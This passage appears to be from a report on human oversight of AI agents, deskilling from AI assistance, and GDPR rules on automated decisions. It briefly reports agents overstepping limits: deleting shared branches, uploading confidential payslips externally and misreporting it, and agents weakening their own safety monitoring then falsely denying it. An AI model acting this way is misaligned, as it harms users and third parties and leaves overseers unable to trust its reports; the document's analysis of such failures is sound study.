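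Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by apparent cause. In 32 per cent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These are mostly signs of people trying to get the job done, so we also can't infer much from them about whether the same people would notice an agent uploading confidential payslips.

Watching an agent is also practical only for short jobs. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. That is longer than the half-hour for which Bainbridge thought people could sustain visual attention when little happens. Some companies have since let agents run for much longer. Anthropic says its customer Nuro has research agents that work overnight and submit finished code for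 review by morning. Nobody is in a position to interrupt these agents, and the engineers judge only the result.

People seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. Anthropic studied agents that other organisations build on its models and estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

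Turning off routine approval requests therefore looks reasonable, since they catch so little, but it is still unproven that monitoring has replaced them. A fair test would be to plant a harmful action in sessions without approvals and count how many users stopped it in time or noticed it afterwards. Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, since this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit if regulators agreed, but its planted-command test supports the argument. It doesn't follow that an organisation can drop approvals without replacing them.

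### The strain of overseeing

The testers' decline from 17 to 5 per cent could come from tiredness or from habit, since people who see many harmless requests come to expect more of them. Breaks might help with tiredness, but countering habit would require fewer requests.

Researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers about tiredness and published the results in *Harvard Business Review* in 2026. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* that workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight reported 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload. People who used up to three AI tools said they had become more productive, but those who used four or more reported much lower productivity.

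According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the survey's main question was whether people had ever experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity, and 14 per cent of AI users said yes. Some described a buzzing feeling, slower decisions and headaches.

All of this is self-reported. The question named AI as the cause, and respondents could answer yes after a single bad afternoon. People with demanding jobs may both oversee more AI and feel more tired, even if the AI isn't what tires them. BCG is also a consultancy, and its researchers recommend remedies that consultancies sell, such as redesigning jobs and training staff. The survey makes it plausible that close oversight is hard work, but it can't show how many errors a tired supervisor misses.

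### When an agent should ask

How closely a person has to watch an agent depends partly on when the agent stops on its own. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), and 13 per cent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It is unknown whether it stopped at the right moments, and some of its questions may have been unnecessary.

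Failures to ask are easier to recognise. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a software project. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

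An agent that asks about everything is no better, because its questions become another stream of requests to click through. It has to weigh the burden of a question against the expected harm of a wrong guess, much as a router weighs the burden of deferring a case. Suppose a question takes one minute of the supervisor's time, and the agent is 95 per cent sure what she meant. If a wrong guess would take two hours to repair, guessing leads to six minutes of repair on average, so the agent should ask. If she could reverse the mistake in five minutes, the average is 15 seconds and the agent should carry on. This works only if the agent notices that an instruction is ambiguous and can estimate roughly how likely its guess is to be right.

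Developers try to train this judgement. Anthropic's account of how it builds trustworthy agents describes putting Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewarding it for pausing instead of assuming. The account distinguishes gaps an agent can fill by looking something up from questions of preference that only the user can answer. For instance, an agent filing travel expenses might look up the limit on hotel bills, but it should first ask whether it may search the company's shared drive for the policy.

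OpenAI relies more on an agreement at the start. Its *Model Spec* (2025), the published guidelines for how its models should behave, requires an agent and its user to share an understanding of which goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must pause. An agent that books a business trip might confirm a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours before it buys anything. If it later finds a better option outside those terms, it must ask, even if the change seems to benefit the user. Any other agents it gives work to must keep to the same terms. OpenAI warns against setting the terms so narrowly that users get into the habit of confirming everything.

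This combines plan approval with limits set in advance, and it would probably have helped the bank. An obvious term to agree on is that no files leave the bank, and an agent that kept to it would have asked about the payslips.

### Steps that cannot be undone

The agent can also make its mistakes less harmful. OpenAI tells its models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse, to make backups before irreversible steps, and to try a dry run first where they can. An agent asked to clear out an inbox, for example, should archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them, and show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. If the bank's agent had moved the refused applications to an archive, somebody could have restored them the following week, and the supervisor's slowness to interrupt would hardly have mattered. No similar precaution would have helped with the payslips,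 because the bank can't recall a file from a public website.

Agents could request approval only for the few actions that nobody can reverse. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions on its public platform appear to be irreversible, or one or two in a run of 200. A supervisor who gets two requests has time to read them properly. The share will be higher for some agents, such as one that writes to customers all day, and the estimate relies on Claude's own classification. An agent that misjudges which actions it can reverse will also request approval for the wrong ones.

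Anyone who watches an agent or checks its work afterwards needs a true account of what it did and why. Anthropic gives the example of an agent told to reduce the number of customers who leave, which starts writing to the facilities team about office layouts. This looks like a malfunction until the agent explains that customers leave more often when their sales representative sits in a noisy open-plan area. The explanation lets a supervisor check whether the claim about noise is true. Without it, she would probably interrupt reasonable work.

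OpenAI asks its models to document their actions and how to reverse them. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic uses in training and which Askell and Carlsmith largely wrote, starts its list of what Claude should be with not undermining appropriate human oversight. These guidelines describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models don't yet fully follow its guidelines. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had read routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, one of which then falsely denied having done so.

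So an agent's summary of its own work is convenient but can't be the only record. The bank's computer systems should log every action somewhere the agent can't edit, and somebody should compare the log with the summary from time to time. If the summary reads "converted the payslips" and the log shows an upload to an outside website, the bank can at least warn the applicants.

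## Efficiency now against cognitive flexibility later

A loan officer who relies on a good model gets through more files and makes fewer mistakes on the ordinary ones. Suppose that after she has worked this way for three years, a delivery company opens in town and pays its drivers by the job. Their income varies from week to week, and the model scores them badly because it was trained on people with salaries. The bank kept the officer partly for cases like this, but she can help only if she notices that her usual way of reading a file no longer works and finds a better one.

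Cognitive flexibility is the ability to change one's approach when a situation stops fitting the routine. It differs from skill, which is how well somebody carries out an approach she already knows. An officer can check payslips quickly and accurately and still demand them from drivers who never get any. Flexibility also differs from effort, which is how hard she thinks, and from persistence, which is how long she carries on when stuck. Persistence can do harm if she keeps trying a method that can't work. But flexibility depends partly on all three, since a person who gives up immediately won't find a new approach, and a person with few skills has few approaches to switch to.

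### How routines narrow thinking

Bainbridge's plant operators lost their skill because they no longer used it. An officer who stops assessing files herself may likewise forget how to assess them in ways that differ from the model's. But people can also become less flexible even when they practise constantly.

The American psychologist Abraham Luchins showed this in experiments published in 1942. Participants had to measure out an exact amount of water using three jars of known sizes. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, the solution is to fill the second jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. After several problems that needed this method, Luchins gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The long method still works, but it is much quicker to fill the first jar and pour off 3 units. Most of the practised participants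 used the long method anyway, while people who hadn't done the earlier problems usually saw the short one. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, only the short method works, and many of the practised participants failed to find it.

These people still had all their skills, but they had become so good at one method that they stopped looking for others. A bank would struggle to detect the same change in its officers, because their results on ordinary files would look excellent.

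AI might strengthen this fixation or weaken it. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) describes one study in which generative AI made people less fixated and more creative when coming up with ideas. In another, people who used AI-generated images in a design task produced fewer and less varied ideas, and some became fixated on the AI's image instead of the original example.

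*Exploratory Responsiveness and Adaptive Rigidity under AI-Assisted Optimization* (2026) proposes a theory that the same amount of AI help narrows people's thinking more if it arrives before they have explored the problem themselves. The theory predicts that people who got early help will be slower to abandon the AI's approach when evidence contradicts it, though they should recover with unaided practice.

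An officer also needs to see exceptions to learn how to handle them. If the model decides most cases alone, she never sees the exceptions that look ordinary on paper. If she approves every estimate, she sees them, but the model has already given an answer, so she has less reason to work out what is odd about them.

Finally, experiments have found that people who take advice from the same AI make increasingly similar choices. Each person becomes more accurate but has less knowledge that the AI lacks, and a simulation based on these experiments suggests that groups of advised people then do much worse than groups without AI. Suppose five officers each get 70 per cent of difficult files right, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote among them is right about 84 per cent of the time. If the AI raises each officer to 75 per cent but leads them all to make the same mistakes, the vote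 is right only 75 per cent of the time. The five are also less likely to disagree about an unfamiliar kind of applicant.

### Taking the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiments on what happens when people lose AI help. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants worked on a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others worked without AI. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants in the first group could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could solve or skip.

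| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak participants probably remained in the AI group. The second experiment tested people before they had access to the AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment could easily be due to chance, though it was clearer in the reading experiment.

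People who used AI may simply have learned less in the quarter of an hour, so these gaps don't show that AI destroyed an ability they already had. Many of them had practised copying, while those without AI had just practised on the same kind of problem and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Participants could also skip problems without losing pay, whereas a loan officer who skipped a difficult file would soon be criticised for it.

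In the second experiment, the researchers also asked people how they had used the AI:

| Main use of the AI | Share of AI group | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Never had AI (comparison group) | | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as those who had worked without AI, and the harm was concentrated among people who asked for answers. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have done well because of the same traits that led them to ask. People who ignored the AI scored 12 points higher than the comparison group, although both had worked unaided. All the groups had scored similarly on the short test at the start, but its three easy fraction problems couldn't measure determination.

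Everyone took the final test immediately, so these experiments can't show how long the effect lasts. As evidence of lasting harm, Liu and colleagues cite *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, in which students who had studied with ChatGPT did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. Those students had learned less new material, which is different from losing an ability they already had. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that early studies of AI don't establish a persistent decline after people stop using it.

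### A button that gives the answer

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested whether deducting points for help makes people think for themselves. They gave 124 people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. Everyone worked unaided at the start and end. In the 20 minutes between, some could press a button that revealed the position of one object. Participants earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points for each press.

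People pressed the cheap button about 6.7 times on average and the expensive one 3.3 times. Between the first and last stages, people with no button improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with the expensive button by 1.66, and those with the cheap one by 1.32. This order is what we would expect if easy help displaces learning, but the evidence is weak, because even the largest gap passes only a lenient statistical test. All the groups were equally accurate at the end, but the cheap-button group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had help.

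The number of requests didn't predict how much people learned once the researchers allowed for initial ability, but the time people spent thinking before asking did. An extra minute of independent work out of the 20 was associated with about 1.5 per cent higher accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster answers in the final stage. Keen people may both think longer and learn more, so the correlation doesn't prove that making people wait would help them.

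A chess experiment gives stronger evidence because it lasted 12 weeks and its participants wanted to learn. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani randomly divided more than 200 chess-club students into two groups. According to the project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, both groups played on the same software, which alerted them to important positions and explained the best move afterwards if they missed it. One group could also press a button at any time to reveal the best move.

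Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that the students with the button improved by 30 per cent and the others by 64 per cent. Requests for help rose from about 5 a game in the first week to 11 in the last. The harm came from requests on problems that were difficult but within the student's reach, while requests about trivial or hopeless positions made little difference. Students with the button also played 24 per cent fewer training games, and many said that using it made success less satisfying. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* adds that the gap in improvement persisted in tests weeks after the training ended.

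The students knew that they were asking too often. Better players showed no more restraint, although highly motivated students lost less. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models this kind of temptation mathematically. In the model, AI can leave a junior researcher worse off even if she never uses it, because resisting it takes self-control, but it can also increase learning in some circumstances.

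Both chess groups had AI, so the experiment is evidence against unlimited AI answers, not against AI help in general. Glessmer (2026) notes that both groups learned more than students without access to the platform. That comparison is less reliable because the students without access weren't part of the study.

### The Polish endoscopists

Relying on AI may keep a chess student from acquiring a skill, and it may also erode the skills of an experienced professional. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of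 experience on average.

After its introduction, the AI was active on some days and inactive on others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

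This was an observational study, with no comparison group of centres that continued without AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also questioned whether someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might just have changed their habits. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. Its search found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

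A later Norwegian trial tested for the same effect and did not find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
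|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination, because the three with the lowest initial rates did few examinations in the last phase. The group had also gained many months of experience by then, which could have hidden some deskilling.

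Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when AI was on. If the Polish doctors kept this habit on days without AI, their detection rate would have fallen, and it might have recovered once they stopped using AI altogether. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the AI, since it didn't improve their detection rate, and so had nothing to unlearn. The trial included only six of them, so it can't rule out a moderate decline.

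There is a little evidence in the other direction. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of only six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later performed better on their own than those who had trained without it.

### What these studies leave unmeasured

Nearly all of this research measures unaided performance or persistence, not flexibility. The final fractions and puzzles were like the earlier ones, and the Polish doctors were still looking for adenomas. Luchins's practised participants would have passed such a test easily. The chess experiment comes closest to measuring flexibility, because most games reach positions the players haven't seen before, but a player's results also depend on how many good moves she knows.

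The colonoscopy study could also have come closer to testing cognitive flexibility, but its main measure left out sessile serrated lesions, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas. In a later letter to the journal, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried that doctors now wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically, and so miss lesions that the AI doesn't detect. Budzyń and colleagues replied that the decline might well be larger for serrated lesions, because finding them takes more thought, but nobody has tested this.

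Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change*, looked for an effect of ChatGPT use on general mental ability and found none. Thirty adults did eight sessions of puzzles, reading and similar tasks over four weeks, with half the adults randomly assigned to use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group did several of the tasks faster or more accurately. Everyone also took standard tests of problem solving and verbal comprehension without ChatGPT before and after the four weeks, and the two groups' scores changed by similar amounts.

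The null result is weak evidence that AI is harmless. Comparing two groups of 15 has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, or 15 points on an IQ scale. Testing people twice helps somewhat, but a moderate loss could still go unnoticed, and eight sessions is very little exposure. The groups did not differ on a set of riddles meant to require flexibility, but one group had access to ChatGPT while solving them, so this can't show whether people became less flexible when working without it.

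Aviation offers better evidence on taking over from automation. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising failed instruments. These tasks are closer to cognitive flexibility than controlling the aircraft by hand is. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on them. Sixteen pilots are too few to settle much, and the study didn't compare them with pilots who had never used automation.

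A bank could measure flexibility directly by randomly assigning officers to work with or without the model for six months, then giving everyone files on which the usual approach fails. It would record how long each officer kept using that approach and whether they found another. *Exploratory Responsiveness and Adaptive Rigidity* proposes a similar test, using new problems related to the ones people practised.

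### When the loss outweighs the gain

Even without such a measurement, a bank can work out how large the loss would have to be to matter. Suppose AI raises officers' accuracy by 10 percentage points on routine files, but relying on it lowers their accuracy by 15 points on unfamiliar ones. Both figures are invented. If *u* is the share of files that are unfamiliar, overall accuracy changes by

10 × (1 − *u*) − 15 × *u* = 10 − 25*u*

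The result is positive as long as *u* is below 40 per cent. Hardly any bank has that many unfamiliar files. If *u* is 10 per cent, the officers make 90 fewer mistakes on routine files and 15 more on unfamiliar ones in every 1,000 files, or 75 fewer overall.

Mistakes on unfamiliar files may be more expensive, however. An officer who misjudges a new kind of employer may misjudge everybody who works there. If each of these mistakes costs ten times as much as a routine one, the sum becomes

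10 × (1 − *u*) − 150 × *u* = 10 − 160*u*

and the loss outweighs the gain once more than about 6 per cent of files are unfamiliar. With the same 1,000 files, the bank now saves 90 on routine files and loses 150 on the others.

The threshold depends heavily on figures that a bank would have to guess. The bank can measure the gain on routine files within weeks, but the loss may take years to build up, and a short trial will miss it. The share of unfamiliar files may be close to zero for years and then jump to a third in a recession, when all the officers are out of practice at once. But the calculation only holds if the officers' judgement decides the unfamiliar files. If the model handles those files better than even a well-practised officer would, the bank loses nothing by relying on it.

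### Rationing, hints and practice

The chess experiment is good evidence for limiting access to complete answers. The evidence for charging a price is much weaker, because the logic puzzles showed only small and uncertain differences. Hamsa Bastani also suggests a 30-second delay or a fixed number of requests per session. These would probably encourage people to try first, but the chess experiment didn't test them.

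The evidence for hints is stronger in schools than in workplaces. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found that pupils who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 did worse on their own afterwards, and that a tutoring version with safeguards largely avoided the harm. Results elsewhere are mixed. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a system that guides people to ask for specific help. Their knowledge rose by 1.9 points, compared with 1.2 for people with ordinary AI help, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

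Hints may also have drawbacks. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports an experiment with 121 physics students in which an AI system recommended hints to some and full answers with explanations to others. Among the highest-scoring third, both reduced self-regulated learning (planning and checking one's own study). The drop was 0.48 standard deviations with hints and 0.97 with answers, but this third had only 41 students, too few to show that the two effects differ. Strong students may do better if the system offers help only when they ask.

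Regular unaided work is the obvious remedy for experienced staff. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another of the letters about the Polish study, recommend scheduled periods with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation. This need not reduce efficiency much. Suppose the bank's officers handle a tenth of routine files without the model, and this halves their loss on unfamiliar ones. The average gain on routine files falls from 10 points to 9, and the loss on unfamiliar files from 15 to 7.5. If mistakes on unfamiliar files cost the bank ten times as much as mistakes on routine ones, the practice is worthwhile when more than about 1.3 per cent of files are unfamiliar.

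But unaided work may not halve the loss. The Polish doctors performed almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, and their unaided detection rate still fell, whatever the cause. Those colonoscopies were ordinary work, in which a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out, so practice with feedback might do more.

Simulation can provide that feedback and include rare cases. A bank could take old files with known outcomes, change some so that the usual approach fails, and tell officers afterwards what they missed. The changes would have to vary, because officers who see the same trick every month will learn it, much as Luchins's participants learned their long method. Simulation is still a proposal in the colonoscopy debate, and it would take a trial to show that it keeps doctors or loan officers flexible in real cases.

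### Skills that people can afford to lose

Some lost skills are not worth saving, and few people mind, for example, that they can no longer do long division quickly. Van de Sande and colleagues describe what happened in Poland as "skill reallocation". A doctor who can count on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what each growth is. They think this reallocation becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent, working badly or misleading.

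Everybody notices when an automated system is unavailable, and a hospital can postpone some colonoscopies until it works again. But a misleading system looks the same as one that is working, so somebody has to be able to recognise a wrong answer. People can therefore give up a skill more safely if they can still notice the machine's mistakes without it, and if they have time to relearn it or can call on somebody who still has it.

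Beginners are a harder case, because they may need one skill to learn the next. Liu and colleagues argue that children who never master fractions can't go on to algebra, even though a calculator can do fractions for them. A bank's new officers may likewise need to assess a few hundred ordinary applicants themselves before they can recognise an unusual one.

The bank's officers can safely forget how to calculate a repayment schedule by hand, since software does it reliably and anyone can check the total. They should stay able to judge whether an applicant's account of her income makes sense. The delivery drivers would depend on that judgement, because nothing in their files would indicate to the model that their cases were unusual.

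## What the law counts as human involvement

In several countries, a delivery driver who is refused a loan has different legal rights depending on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Lawmakers have used two techniques to involve people in such decisions. One is a threshold, under which the law forbids decisions made without meaningful human involvement or gives the applicant extra rights. The other is a design duty, which requires the companies that build and use a system to make it possible for people to oversee it, even if a person already decides every case.

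*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI and Shoosmiths on automated decisions in the UK, describes two roles for human review in data protection law. Review helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and it is also a separate compliance task. A loan officer's review, for example, can serve both roles.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known threshold is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The article gives people a right to avoid decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

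An organisation may still leave such a decision entirely to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, the organisation also needs the person's explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

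A person can therefore be involved at two points, during the decision or after it. If an officer plays a real part in the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply. If nobody does, and the bank relies on the applicant's consent, somebody must be available afterwards to reconsider. Under Article 22, an applicant can insist on this second look if the software refused her, but not if an officer did, because she has supposedly had a person's attention already. A bank that can show its officer was involved escapes both the ban and the duty to reconsider, so a lot depends on what counts as involvement.

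### When somebody else's score decides

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), concerns lenders that rely on another company's credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay and sends the estimates to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

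If, as SCHUFA argued, it had made no decision, it would owe the loan applicant no explanation of the refusal, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court closed this gap by treating the score itself as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was too low.

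The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right. An organisation can therefore break it even if no applicant objects. Producing a score that lenders draw on strongly is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies, and the Court left the German court to decide whether German law on scoring provided one.

Under the judgment, if a refusal follows almost automatically from the score, the decisive step came before any person was involved, even if an employee confirms every refusal. The Court took the word "strongly" from the German court's question and put no figure on it. A refusal rate alone can't show how strongly officers rely on the score, because officers who simply copy an accurate score will refuse about the same share of low-scoring applicants as officers who read every file and nearly always agree with the score.

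It is less clear how far this reasoning applies to a bank that runs its own model. The Court was worried about a gap in legal protection when three parties are involved, but a bank that calculates the score itself already holds the information the applicant wants. The applicant's case would then depend on what the bank's officer did.

Authorities elsewhere have also used Article 22 against automated credit checks. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

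### What a reviewer needs

European data protection regulators warn in joint guidelines that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) examines what real involvement requires in its consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). It issued guidelines after the consultation, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (July 2025).

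A reviewer should be able to consider every relevant fact, including those the algorithm leaves out. For example, a fraud system may flag an enormous payment that a person recognises as the result of a misplaced comma, or an empty address field for someone whose address is protected. These resemble Meehl's broken-leg cases. If the reviewer cannot take such facts into account, the decision may still count as solely automated, even though she approved it.

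She also needs to understand roughly how the algorithm reaches its results. Otherwise she would have to redo the whole assessment to judge one output. In medicine and other specialised fields, one person may not be able to master both the subject and the algorithm, so the regulator suggests that a team share the work.

Formal authority to overrule the system isn't enough to count as human involvement. In one of the document's examples, a manager sees that the system has linked an alert about underperformance to the wrong employee, but nobody has shown him how to correct the error. Staff may also hesitate to overrule a system if their employer punishes mistakes harshly. The regulator sets no minimum time per case, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it treats daily targets as a warning sign.

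The screen's design also affects the reviewer's decision. A red risk score can suggest guilt before she has read anything, and she can learn very little from a bare score of 0.5. If the system offers only "yes" and "no", she may no longer be able to arrange an alternative, such as a smaller loan.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens presents these points as questions for organisations to consider rather than a checklist, and accepts that people have their own biases and may weigh some facts worse than an algorithm does. The earlier bail study supports this caution, because the judges had extra facts and full authority to overrule the algorithm, yet most of them still did worse than it. Short hearings may have been partly to blame, but a reviewer can meet all the regulator's conditions and still make decisions less accurate. A regulator can therefore find that a person was meaningfully involved in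 a decision without establishing that the decision was good.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automated decisions about its drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began when 171 French drivers complained to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which took their complaints to the French regulator, the CNIL. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

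Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored how people drove and how customers rated them. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the software suspended some drivers on suspicion of fraud, for example after flagging them for taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. Low customer ratings could also lead to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent removal. Drivers earned nothing from Uber while their accounts were blocked.

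The Dutch regulator found that nobody at Uber took part in these decisions, which CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes as a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The Dutch regulator also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The fine is about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the maximum of 4 per cent, and Sterling describes it as the second-largest under the GDPR.

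Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final decision. Uber calls the fine disproportionate and disputes part of the factual account. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also points out that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one of the five years and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud, so it doesn't show how many people the practice affected.

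The regulator found no human involvement at all, so it didn't need to decide how much would have been enough. Suppose an Uber employee had seen each driver's rating next to the minimum and clicked "confirm". The European guidelines suggest that this would be a token gesture, but the finding against Uber doesn't settle the question. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) predicts that courts and regulators will look to the appeal for guidance on the boundary between flagging a case for a person and in effect deciding it. The appeal may not give them much, because if the court agrees that nobody was involved, it can uphold the finding without defining that boundary. It would have to define it only if it accepts that somebody reviewed the permanent deactivations and then asks what that person did.

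A company that detects fraud in progress has good reason to suspend a driver before anyone can read the file, and an hour's suspension followed by a careful review might do honest drivers very little harm. Article 22 allows this only under its exceptions, which require safeguards. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the proposal would make clear that a company may automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

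People also need to know about such rights to use them. PPC Land also reports a survey by the Dutch authority, which found that nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention.

### Britain allows it, with safeguards

Britain kept its own copy of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) after leaving the EU. Parliament has since replaced Article 22 of that copy with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the change as a move to permission with safeguards, except where sensitive data is involved.

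Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". It doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, and a credit score is a typical example.

The remaining articles set out what follows:

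| Article | Effect |
|---|---|
| 22B | Bars solely automated significant decisions that use sensitive data, unless the person has explicitly consented or the decision meets a test of substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Also bars those that rely on one newly created legal basis for using data. |
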